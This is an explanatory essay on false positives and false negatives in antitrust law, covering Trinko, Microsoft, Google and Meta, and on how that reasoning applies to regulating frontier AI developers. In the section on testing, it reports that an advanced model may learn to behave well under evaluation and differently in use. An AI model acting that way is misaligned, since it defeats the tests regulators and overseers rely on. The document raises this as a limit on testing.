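# Error costs in antitrust and in the regulation of frontier AI

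## What are false positives and false negatives in regulation?

Regulators and courts often have to decide whether to act against a firm before anyone knows whether its conduct is harmful. A false positive is a decision to act against conduct that is harmless or beneficial, and a false negative is a failure to act against conduct that is harmful. The error cost of a wrong decision is the resulting loss to society, including the decision's effect on what other firms do.

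Much of the theory comes from antitrust, the law that protects competition between firms. Manne (2020), in *Error Costs in Digital Markets*, traces error-cost analysis to Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, who applied decision theory to legal rules in 1974, and to Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick, who brought it into antitrust in 1979 to judge when a firm's low prices are meant to drive out rivals.

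The relevant part of antitrust law concerns dominant firms, which have enough market power to act largely free of competitive pressure. The US term for this is monopoly power. Dominance itself is legal in both the US and the EU. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, forbids a firm to gain or keep monopoly power through anticompetitive conduct. *An Enquiry Meet for the Case* (Salop 2017) cites the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision for the point that monopoly power alone is not illegal. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. Abuse is difficult to distinguish from vigorous competition because a price cut or a redesigned product hurts rivals in either case. Commentators usually say that US courts fear false positives more, while EU authorities and courts fear false negatives more and therefore accept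 more false positives.

Governments face a similar choice over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that such systems are usually expensive to develop, useful for many purposes, open to misuse and risky for society as a whole. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes that US regulators oversee the large companies behind the models, as they already do in financial services and insurance. This would bring AI oversight closer to antitrust, which also acts against firms. It is an open question whether the US or the EU balance of errors suits these companies.

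### One developer, four outcomes

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model. The developer's own tests found nothing alarming, but outside evaluators who repeated some of them got mixed results. The regulator can order a delay and further safeguards, or allow the release.

More testing might help, though it would not remove the doubt. Any test uses a finite sample of the model's behaviour, and as Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, point out, a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. Carpenter and Ezell raise two further problems. Testers tend to study the scenarios they have already imagined, and training may teach an advanced model to behave well under test and differently in use. So the regulator has to choose without knowing which column of this table it is in:

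| | The developer's practices are in fact unsafe | The developer's practices are in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator restricts the developer** | Correct: it prevents harm | False positive: society loses or waits for a useful product |
| **Regulator leaves it alone** | False negative: the harm goes ahead | Correct: society gets the product |

Antitrust writers also call a false positive a type I error or over-enforcement, and a false negative a type II error or under-enforcement. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the type I and type II terms to AI, where a type I error is mistakenly blocking an innovation and a type II error is mistakenly allowing one.

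A reasonable decision can still be an error in this sense. A regulator that acts against a developer whose practices were safe has made a false positive, even if all the evidence available at the time suggested the practices were unsafe. Salop compares this to carrying an umbrella on a day when it turns out not to rain.

### The labels depend on the question

In a drug trial, statisticians start from the hypothesis that the drug does not work, and a "positive" result is one that detects an effect. A type I error, or false positive, therefore means approving a useless drug, and a type II error, or false negative, means rejecting one that works. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses the terms this way in its study of the US drug regulator. The labels swap if "positive" refers to a decision to intervene. Approving a useless drug with bad side effects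 is then a false negative, because the regulator failed to intervene, and rejecting an effective drug is a false positive, because the regulator intervened wrongly. Guarding against type I errors means being stricter for a drug regulator but more lenient for an antitrust judge, for whom a type I error is a wrongful intervention.

The same confusion can arise in AI safety testing. An evaluator who checks whether a model can help someone build a weapon would call a detection positive. An evaluator who checks compliance with a standard might call a pass positive, so a "false positive" would be an unsafe model that passed. It is safer to base the labels on whether the regulator intervenes than on which test result is called positive.

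Specialists also mix up type I and type II errors. Devlin and Jacobs's *Antitrust Error* (2010) says in its abstract that the US Supreme Court prefers type I errors to type II, but a few pages into the article it says that the law prefers type II errors to type I. The rest of the argument requires the second version, which is also what other commentators report.

### The break-even probability

The regulator's choice reduces to a short calculation. Let p be the probability, given all the available evidence, that the developer's practices are harmful. Let C(FN) be the cost of a false negative and C(FP) the cost of a false positive, each measured as the extra loss compared with the right decision.

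If the regulator leaves the developer alone, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected error cost is p × C(FN). If it intervenes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(FP). Intervention is the cheaper choice, on average, when

p × C(FN) > (1 − p) × C(FP).

Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even probability, above which the regulator should act:

p* = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN)).

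The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. If a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, it is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

If both errors are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. This is the usual standard of proof in US civil cases, where a claim must be more likely true than not. Manne points out that this standard minimises error costs only if the two costs are equal. Criminal courts require much stronger proof. *Asymmetric Error Costs in Civil Law* (Hazel, 2024) connects the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt with William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the maxim means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as costly as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold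 is 10/11, or about 91%.

Salop gives an antitrust example in which a practice would add $10 million to consumers' wealth if it is beneficial and take away $20 million if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 40%, so permitting the practice yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, an expected loss of $2 million. A court that minimised expected cost would therefore prohibit the practice even though it is probably beneficial. The formula gives the same answer, since 40% is above the break-even probability of 10/30, or 33%.

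Two regulators can read the same file on the AI developer, agree that the chance of harm is 40%, and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose the first thinks a false positive costs 3 units and a false negative costs 1. Intervening then has an expected cost of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and holding back has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so it holds back. The second reverses the two costs, so intervening has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, holding back has an expected cost of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and it intervenes. They will disagree whenever the probability they agree on is between 25% and 75%, so arguing about the test results will resolve their disagreement only if it moves the probability out of that range.

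Salop also writes the rule in odds, which separates the regulator's starting belief from the evidence in the case. Suppose experience suggests that a kind of conduct is twice as likely to be harmful as beneficial. If the two errors cost the same, the regulator should clear the firm only if the evidence is more than twice as likely to come from beneficial conduct as from harmful. If a false negative costs three times as much as a false positive, the evidence must be more than six times as likely to come from beneficial conduct.

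The costs belong to a particular measure. Kaivanto stresses that nobody can state the cost of mistaken intervention until someone has said what the intervention is. Delaying a safe model by a month wastes far less than banning it, so the break-even probability for the delay is lower, provided the delay would prevent as much of the harm. (Harm that the measure would not have prevented does not count towards C(FN), because the regulator would have suffered it either way.)

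These calculations require numbers, and Manne thinks antitrust judges facing a new business practice know neither the probability of harm nor its size. That is a fair warning against false precision, but a regulator who declines to estimate the numbers must still restrict the firm or leave it alone, and either choice implies a view about where the threshold lies.

### Costs outside the simple rule

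The rule leaves out the cost of running the system. Manne includes in this cost making and enforcing rules, gathering and weighing evidence, and firms' own spending on compliance. Some harmful conduct is not worth the expense of stopping. Manne quotes Frank Easterbrook, the judge whose 1984 article made error costs a general theory of antitrust: "We do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets." More evidence makes errors rarer but takes money and time to gather, so at some point another round of testing costs more than the mistakes it would prevent. Courts limit these costs with filters, such as rules on who may sue, which exclude some cases, including a few with merit.

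For AI these costs could be large. Under approval regulation, a developer may not release a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the expense of this approach comes from the experiments done before the regulator decides. Supervision after release also requires staff. They note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nothing similar exists for frontier AI developers.

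The rule also leaves out firms that no regulator ever investigates but that watch what happens to others and adjust. Hylton (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, points out that when a judgment can run to billions of dollars (US antitrust law triples the damages), even a small risk of error may lead an innocent firm to change what it does. This is the chilling effect, in which firms give up beneficial conduct because they fear a wrongful penalty. Hazel finds the same idea outside antitrust, in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel case in which the Supreme Court accepted that more false statements about public officials would go unpunished, because the fear of liability would otherwise stifle legitimate debate.

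Leniency changes behaviour too. If the regulator lets an unsafe developer release its model, competitors may conclude that they can cut their own safety work. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) accounts for such effects by treating the amount of evidence a court should demand as a trade-off between deterring harmful acts and chilling useful ones. Kaplow observes in a related paper that the familiar comparison of type I and type II errors concerns what happens after a decision, as in medical treatment. Unlike a disease, a firm may behave better when the decision-maker becomes stricter.

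Deterrence can go wrong even when every decision is right. Salop imagines a rule that makes a certain practice always lawful. Judges would apply it without mistakes, but it would deter none of the harmful versions of the practice. The size of such effects is hard to estimate because it depends on what firms would have done under a rule that nobody has tried. Salop suggests presuming that the two errors cost about the same, and departing from this presumption where concerns about deterrence in a specific area justify it.

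### Frequency, cost and preference

People arguing about error often conflate how frequently a mistake happens, how much each one costs, and which mistake a legal system would rather risk. An example from Hylton separates frequency from cost. Under legal standard A, a court wrongly acquits with probability 1/4 and wrongly convicts with probability 1/5. Under standard B, the two probabilities are swapped. Both standards produce errors 45% of the time. But if a wrongful acquittal costs $1 and a wrongful conviction costs $2, A is better because its expected cost is $0.65, compared with $0.70 for B. If the costs are swapped, B is better by the same amount.

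In drug approval, trial designers conventionally cap the chance that a useless drug wins approval at 2.5%, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo used US data on the burden of disease to calculate the cap that would minimise total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer they got 27.9%, far looser than the convention, because patients with little time left lose less by trying a drug that fails than by missing one that works. For prostate cancer they got 1.2%, somewhat stricter than the convention.

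Devlin and Jacobs similarly criticize US antitrust courts for treating every false positive as equally likely and equally costly, and for applying one preference to all kinds of conduct. They think courts should instead ask how often each error occurs for a given kind of conduct, how severe it is and how long its effects last. In *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, Baker (2015) regards decision theory as neutral but argues that antitrust conservatives, in applying it, overstate how common and how significant false positives are, and understate both for false negatives.

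A legal system can settle on which kind of error to avoid while people still dispute which kind does more harm. Easterbrook held that false positives do more harm than false negatives, because markets wear down monopolies faster than courts correct their own mistakes. Wright and Mungan, in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, think this ranking is sound and say that US monopolisation law has fully adopted it, but they concede that the ranking is very difficult to test.

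## Why does US antitrust law worry most about condemning lawful conduct?

The usual explanation begins with Easterbrook's 1984 article, *The Limits of Antitrust*. Easterbrook was then a law professor at the University of Chicago and became a federal judge the following year. He assumed that courts would keep making mistakes, sometimes condemning lawful conduct and sometimes allowing unlawful conduct, and asked which kind of mistake would do more lasting damage.

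### Easterbrook's premises

When a monopolist charges well above its costs, its profits attract competitors, and prices fall as they enter. If a court wrongly permits a harmful practice, the loss to consumers should therefore shrink over time. Easterbrook conceded that this process might take a long time, and he described the purpose of antitrust as speeding it up.

No such process wears down a mistaken judgment. Once a court condemns a practice, any other firm that uses it risks a lawsuit, even if its own customers would benefit. In 1911, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Dr. Miles* that a manufacturer could not set minimum prices for the shops that sold its goods. Economists later argued that minimum prices can help customers, because they protect shops that spend money on advice and service from discounters that do not. The Court overruled *Dr. Miles* in 2007, ninety-six years after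 deciding it. (For nearly four decades of that time Congress let states exempt the practice, so legislatures can sometimes repair what courts leave alone.)

Easterbrook also thought that courts were bad at judging unfamiliar practices. Firms try many ways of making and selling things. Most fail, and those that survive may work for reasons that nobody, including the firm, can yet explain. Economists may need decades to find those reasons, but a judge has to decide sooner. The judge sees a large firm, an odd contract and an injured rival, and monopoly is the easiest explanation. Easterbrook believed that most such practices were beneficial, so he expected a court that condemned whatever it did not understand to be wrong most of the time.

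Easterbrook also argued that a practice that lowers costs saves money on every unit sold, while a monopoly, as many economists count it, wastes only the value of the sales that no longer happen. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at their cost of $10. A new practice cuts the cost by 50 cents but also lets the firm charge $11, and sales fall to 90. The firm saves 90 × $0.50, or $45, and the loss on the ten missing sales is about $5, so society is about $40 better off. But the remaining buyers pay a dollar more per unit, so consumers are about $95 worse off. Easterbrook's ranking of the two errors is therefore easier to defend if one counts the firm's gains as well as its customers' losses.

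Together these premises imply that a court should require much stronger evidence before it intervenes. A false negative costs less if monopolies correct themselves, and a false positive costs more if precedents persist. If most practices are harmless, a court should also presume that any given practice is unlikely to be harmful. Suppose that one unfamiliar practice in five is harmful and that a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative. Under the odds rule that Salop uses, a court should condemn such a practice only if the evidence is more than twelve times as likely to arise when the conduct is harmful as when it is beneficial.

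Easterbrook therefore wanted courts to use a series of filters to dismiss most claims early. A court would ask whether the defendant had any market power and whether the evidence was consistent with a fall in output. It would also be suspicious of a plaintiff that competed with the defendant, since an efficient firm hurts its rivals. This argument rests on claims about how markets and courts behave, which critics such as Baker dispute.

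### Private suits, treble damages and juries

Easterbrook's argument could apply in any country with open markets and fallible courts. The US has further reasons for caution, mostly because of private lawsuits. Under Section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss, plus lawyers' fees. Private plaintiffs bring most US antitrust cases. Many compete with the firm they are suing, so Easterbrook's suspicion applies to them.

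Trebling damages makes sense if violations often go undetected. If only one violator in three pays, tripling the award makes the expected penalty equal to the harm done. But an innocent firm that loses in court also pays triple, which adds to the chilling effect and may persuade firms to settle weak claims.

Juries decide many suits for damages, and they usually give no reasons, which makes their errors hard to find and correct. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited two examples in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). In *Concord Boat* (2000), a jury awarded boat builders more than $44 million against an engine manufacturer after a ten-week trial. An appeals court then rejected one of the claims and set aside the entire award, because nobody could tell how much of it the jury had assigned to that claim. In *Spectrum Sports* (1993), the trial judge's instructions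 had allowed a jury to find an attempt to monopolise a market without any proof of what the market was.

US federal judges are also generalists. A district judge may hear only one monopolisation case in a career, has no staff of economists, and learns about the industry largely from witnesses the two sides chose.

Congress and the Constitution provide for treble damages and juries, so courts cannot abolish them. Over the past half-century, courts have instead narrowed the definition of unlawful conduct. But the narrower definition also binds the government when it seeks only an order to stop the conduct and a judge decides the case alone, as happened with Microsoft, Google and Meta. Some of the caution in US law therefore applies even in cases without treble damages or juries, which are part of the reason for it.

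### The telephone network case

Before 1996, Verizon's predecessor had the exclusive right to provide local telephone service in its part of New York State. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened such markets by requiring established companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors at prices based on cost. Verizon also had to give competitors access to its computer systems for placing orders, which they needed to connect their own customers.

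In late 1999 competitors complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and New York's Public Service Commission investigated. Under a settlement with the FCC, Verizon made a "voluntary contribution" of $3 million to the US Treasury, and the state commission's orders made it liable to its competitors for $10 million. It also had to report on its performance, weekly to one regulator and daily to the other. The FCC ended its settlement in June 2000, and the state commission relaxed its reporting rules a month later.

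The day after Verizon signed the settlement, a small law firm sued it. The Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko bought its local telephone service from AT&T, one of Verizon's competitors. The firm claimed, on behalf of itself and similar customers, that Verizon had filled rivals' orders late or not at all to discourage people from leaving Verizon, and that this was monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. A trial judge dismissed the antitrust claim and an appeals court revived it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Verizon in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). No court held a trial on why the orders had gone unfilled. The justices held that the complaint, even if true, did not describe an antitrust violation.

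Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of the nine justices, first explained that Congress had specified that the 1996 Act did not change antitrust law, so breaching the Act's duty to share was not automatically an antitrust violation. The plaintiff needed support from older cases, which generally let a firm choose whom it deals with.

The most helpful exception was *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains withdrew from a joint lift ticket with the owner of a fourth, then refused to sell tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. Turning away profitable sales suggested it expected to gain more by weakening the rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never leased out its network voluntarily, so its reluctance to do so at a regulated, cost-based price was not evidence of its motives.

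The Supreme Court then considered whether to create a new exception, weighing what an antitrust suit would add against the harm it might do. It thought a suit would add little. The FCC had let Verizon into the long-distance market only after the company committed to opening its local network, and could suspend that permission if Verizon broke the commitment. When orders went unfilled, the regulators imposed penalties and monitored Verizon's efforts to fix the problem. Scalia called this regime "an effective steward of the antitrust function". He added that where nothing in the regulatory scheme performs that function, "the benefits of antitrust are worth its sometimes considerable disadvantages."

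On the other side, Scalia weighed the costs of mistakes. He quoted the Court's 1986 decision in *Matsushita*, a case about low-priced Japanese televisions, which said that mistaken judgments against firms are especially harmful because they "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect". A firm might respond slowly to a rival's order for reasons that have nothing to do with exclusion. Complaints about such delays would be technical and extremely numerous, and judging them would be daunting for "a generalist antitrust court". Scalia added that even without false positives, a court would be poorly placed to supervise the detailed daily obligations that an effective decree would require.

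Writers on error costs quote the passage on false positives far more often than the one on regulation, but the argument depends on both. Suppose Verizon's conduct, if anticompetitive, would do 10 units of harm to society, and wrongly condemning it would do 2. The break-even probability that the conduct is anticompetitive is then 2/12, or about 17%. If regulators already prevent nine-tenths of the harm, an antitrust suit can prevent at most 1 unit, and the break-even probability rises to 2/3, or about 67%. A judge could therefore rule against the law firm in *Trinko* and for a similar plaintiff in an unregulated industry while holding the same view of how harmful false positives are.

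The other three justices would have decided the case on narrower grounds. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for them that the law firm's injury came entirely from AT&T's and that AT&T was in a far better position to sue. They expressed no view on whether Verizon had broken Section 2.

### How far *Trinko* reaches

*Trinko* can be read broadly, as a general presumption that courts should resolve doubts about a dominant firm's conduct in its favour, or much more narrowly. Scalia warned against "an undue expansion" of liability under Section 2, which is a reason to avoid creating new offences but doesn't justify narrowing existing ones. He left *Aspen Skiing* in place, though he put it at or near the outer boundary of the law. The claim concerned a refusal to help competitors, and the Court's reasons for caution apply particularly to such cases. Forced sharing may discourage both sides from investing,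 requires judges to set prices, and brings rivals into negotiations that could lead to collusion. A case about deceiving customers or threatening suppliers raises few of these problems.

The narrower readings fit the opinion better because its reasoning depends so heavily on the regulators. But the general remark about false positives is easy to quote out of context, and briefs and articles about unregulated industries have long cited it.

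### Microsoft and the firms it held back

Three years before *Trinko*, the D.C. Circuit condemned Microsoft's conduct even though nobody could show what effect it had. Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for PCs with Intel-compatible processors. Developers wrote most programs for Windows because it had the most users, and users chose Windows because it had the most programs.

Netscape's web browser, Navigator, and Java, a set of programming technologies from Sun Microsystems, threatened to break this circle because both worked on several operating systems. If developers wrote programs for Navigator or Java, customers could run them on other systems and would have less reason to buy Windows. In the mid-1990s neither product was close to replacing Windows.

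Microsoft tried to keep it that way. It restricted what PC makers could do with rival browsers, and it gave Java developers tools that produced programs which ran only on Windows, while letting them believe the programs would run on other systems. Its goal, according to one internal document, was to "Kill cross-platform Java by grow[ing] the polluted Java market." Microsoft also threatened to stop distributing Intel's technologies with Windows unless Intel stopped helping Sun. It offered the court no competitive justification for the deception or the threat.

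Microsoft argued that the plaintiffs had failed to prove causation, because Windows might have kept its monopoly even without Microsoft's conduct. The trial judge had himself found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to the market if Microsoft had left them alone.

The appeals court rejected this. It held that when the government sues for an order against the conduct, a court may infer causation if the conduct reasonably appears capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. The judges called this test "rather edentulous", meaning toothless. They found that it was met because excluding young competitors is the kind of conduct that can help preserve a monopoly, and because Navigator and Java were real potential threats at the time.

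The court gave two reasons for being so lenient. Nobody can reliably reconstruct how a technology would have developed without the exclusion. And if the plaintiff had to do so, a monopolist would be safest when it excluded a rival early, before the rival could prove its potential. The court therefore placed the uncertainty on the firm that had created it. Quoting the antitrust treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, it wrote that a defendant must to some degree "suffer the uncertain consequences of its own undesirable conduct".

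This is compatible with *Trinko* because the two courts faced different doubts. In *Trinko* it was unclear whether the conduct was exclusionary at all, since a late order might be deliberate or the result of a software fault. The *Microsoft* plaintiffs had already shown that the conduct was exclusionary, and the court was unsure only about its effect. A firm can avoid liability under the *Microsoft* rule by not deceiving developers, and society loses nothing when it does. Liability would be harder to avoid under a rule that treated slow service as monopolisation. The Supreme Court quoted *Microsoft* in *Trinko* for the point that exclusion and honest competition both take many forms, so the two courts agreed that they can be hard to tell apart.

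The D.C. Circuit also did not accept much of what the government had asked for. It threw out the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, because the plaintiffs had not properly defined that market or shown that it was hard to enter. It ordered reconsideration, under a different legal standard, of whether Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows. And it cancelled the trial judge's order to split the company in two.

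The appeals court cancelled the break-up for several reasons. The trial judge had refused to hear evidence about it, although Microsoft offered 23 witnesses and warned that shareholders might lose hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought that only "actual experience" could settle what would happen. The appeals judges replied that a prediction is still a question of fact, on which both sides are entitled to give evidence. The trial judge had explained the order in four paragraphs, and it rested partly on findings that no longer stood. He had also given secret interviews to journalists during the case, so a different judge had to take over.

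The court held that an inference of causation could justify an order to stop the conduct, but that breaking up the company would require "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly. This fits the error-cost rule, since splitting up a company by mistake does much more harm than wrongly forbidding a contract term. In 2002 the new judge imposed conduct rules, including a duty to disclose technical information. The D.C. Circuit approved them in 2004, and the European Commission fined Microsoft that same year in a separate case over the disclosure of similar information.

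The judges also worried that the market was changing faster than courts could decide cases. Just over six years had passed since the first of the disputed conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and an order to stop the conduct might by then achieve little. They still saw a role for courts in fast-moving markets, because a late judgment still clarifies the rules for law-abiding firms and the threat of private damages deters the others.

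### Google and the arrival of chatbots

A trial judge, Amit Mehta, had to apply these ideas to Google just as AI was changing its market. In 2024 he ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in internet search. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. About half of all US searches went through those defaults. Following *Microsoft*, Judge Mehta inferred that the agreements had helped to preserve the monopoly, without finding that Google would have lost it otherwise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the remedy a year later in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

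Google argued that the court could go beyond banning the unlawful contract terms only if the government proved that Google would have lost its dominance without them. Judge Mehta rejected this because, as in *Microsoft*, he thought judges could not tell where innovation would have led. He instead adopted a sliding scale that requires stronger evidence of causation for more drastic remedies.

He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, which it had not used to impose the unlawful restrictions. He also let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, as long as the deals were not exclusive, because a ban would almost certainly cause substantial harm to the companies that receive the money and to consumers.

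Judge Mehta wrote that courts usually settle disputes about the past, but that in this case he had "to gaze into a crystal ball and look to the future". He admitted to having no expertise in search engines, advertising sales or AI engineering, and advised judges in his position to be humble. He also said he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if competition did not substantially recover, in a passage quoted by MLex, a regulatory news service. A judge who can tighten a remedy later risks less by starting with a mild one, though the mild remedy may still allow harm in the meantime.

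Generative AI changed the case against Google between the first trial and the remedies hearing. No witness at the trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. The judge found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines. He noted that Google was still dominant and had lost no market share to any existing rival.

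Judge Mehta treated competition from AI partly as a reason to do more, though Google had argued that it was a reason to do less. To keep Google from extending its dominance in search into AI, he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI assistant and its Gemini app, and made AI companies such as OpenAI eligible for the shared data. As in *Microsoft*, the law protected a young technology before anyone knew whether it would succeed.

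Commentators disagree about how much the AI evidence should have counted. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* treats the episode as support for Easterbrook's first premise, on the grounds that the government sued in 2020 and a new technology had already disrupted Google's business by the time the court was ready to act. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* is more sceptical, citing estimates that generative AI accounted for less than 1% of website traffic in mid-2025 and that Google handled 373 times as many searches as ChatGPT in 2024. Those figures come from early in a fast-growing market, so they are weak evidence of where it was heading. But the Reason Foundation's account omits that Google's share of search had risen from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, so if the market did correct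 itself, it took a long time to start.

Others think the remedies in both of Google's recent US cases were too lenient. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had earlier ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in advertising technology, declined to break up that business. Sandeep Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that two judges found violations yet left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons".

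Both sides have appealed in the search case. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision on payments. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports state enforcers' argument that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google wants the whole verdict overturned. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its central claim that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", which amounts to calling the verdict a false positive. The parties asked the court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December 2026.

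### Meta and a market that moved

In November 2025 James Boasberg, another judge of the same district court, ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in its case against Meta. Meta, then called Facebook, had bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC cleared both purchases at the time but sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had made them to remove threats to its monopoly in "personal social networking". If the FTC was right in 2020, its earlier clearances were false negatives.

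In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia required the FTC to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, regardless of its position in 2012 or 2014. He did so because the statute under which the FTC sued applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

By 2025 it was hard to show that Meta had a monopoly. TikTok had arrived in the US in 2018. Its AI algorithm chose videos to suit each user's interests, so it could compete without first building a network of the user's friends. Meta responded by copying the format. Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. The judge concluded that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and has no monopoly.

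Judge Boasberg resolved the doubtful points through the burden of proof, which was on the FTC, rather than by weighing the cost of false positives against the cost of false negatives. Meta's high profits might have come from monopoly, but the FTC had not ruled out good management or risky investments that paid off. Meta's apps had improved, though perhaps less than they would have with more competition. Boasberg wrote that proof about such an "unknown counterfactual is elusive", and he did not give the FTC the benefit of that doubt. In *Microsoft* the same kind of doubt had counted against the company, but only after the plaintiffs had proved both a monopoly and exclusionary conduct.

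The Meta ruling is good evidence that a strong position in a technology market can erode without help from a court, but weaker evidence that waiting did little harm. TikTok launched six years after Facebook bought Instagram, and the judge did not need to decide whether users were worse off during that time. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta again relies on the argument that little of what people see in its apps now comes from their friends.

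## Why is EU competition law readier to risk condemning lawful conduct?

In the Meta case, doubts about what more competition would have achieved counted against the FTC, because it had the burden of proof. The European Commission, the EU's main competition authority, also has the burden of proof, but it has less to prove than a US plaintiff. For some kinds of conduct, it can also shift the burden to the dominant firm early in the case.

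### The special responsibility of dominant firms

Article 102 gives only a few examples of abuse, such as unfair prices and tying, so the EU courts have worked out most of its meaning case by case. In 1983, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in a case about Michelin's discounts to tyre dealers that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair competition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), such a firm may therefore have to avoid practices that its smaller rivals are free to use. It may still defend its commercial interests by reasonable and proportionate means, and it does nothing wrong if less efficient rivals fail because customers prefer its products.

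US law also imposes extra restrictions on monopolists, so the phrase matters less than what each authority has to prove. One difference is that EU law covers firms with smaller market shares. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission considers dominance unlikely below a market share of 40%. US courts seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market, and they usually require a share well above that.

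The Commission must then show that the conduct departs from "competition on the merits", meaning competition through better or cheaper products, and that it is capable of excluding rivals. The exclusion must be "more than hypothetical", but the Commission need not prove that any rival has suffered. Showing that the conduct makes exclusion more likely is enough, even if other causes contribute. The Commission also need not show direct harm to consumers, because the EU courts treat damage to the structure of competition as an indirect harm to them.

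This is close to the lenient causation test that the D.C. Circuit applied to Microsoft. The two systems differ more over harm to consumers, as in predatory pricing. In the US, a plaintiff must prove that the firm sold below cost and had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later through higher prices. The Supreme Court reasoned that customers simply benefit from the low prices unless prices rise again. EU courts do not require proof that the firm could recover its losses, so below-cost pricing may be an abuse in the EU even when it is lawful in the US for lack of that proof.

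### Microsoft's refusal to share

In September 1998 Sun Microsystems wrote to Microsoft asking for the technical information that its Solaris operating system needed to communicate smoothly with Windows. Microsoft did not provide it, and in December Sun complained to the Commission.

Sun wanted to sell operating systems for work group servers, the machines that handle file sharing, printing and logins in an office. Almost every office PC ran Windows, so a server that worked badly with Windows was hard to sell. In 1994, when Microsoft was new to the server market, it licensed some of its technology to AT&T, and Sun later built a product on it. In 2001 Microsoft and AT&T decided not to extend the licence to newer technology, and Sun's product gradually lost its appeal. The Commission concluded that Microsoft had shared information while it needed to attract customers and stopped once its own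 servers were established.

Between 1996 and 2002 Microsoft's share of operating systems for servers costing under $25,000 rose from 25% to 65%. Novell, the former leader, saw its share of file and print servers fall from 33% to 24% in two years. Customers in a survey rated the systems of Microsoft's rivals higher on reliability and security, which made it more plausible that they were switching to Microsoft for compatibility rather than because its product was better.

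In March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had committed two abuses, refusing to supply this "interoperability information" and selling Windows only with Windows Media Player included. It fined Microsoft €497 million, which according to Mondaq's *Lessons from Microsoft* was the largest fine it had ever imposed on a single company. It also ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the media player and to disclose the specifications of its communication protocols, the rules by which the machines exchange information, but not its source code.

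Microsoft challenged the decision. In September 2007 the EU's second-highest court, now called the General Court, upheld nearly all of it (Court of First Instance, 2007).

### When a firm must share

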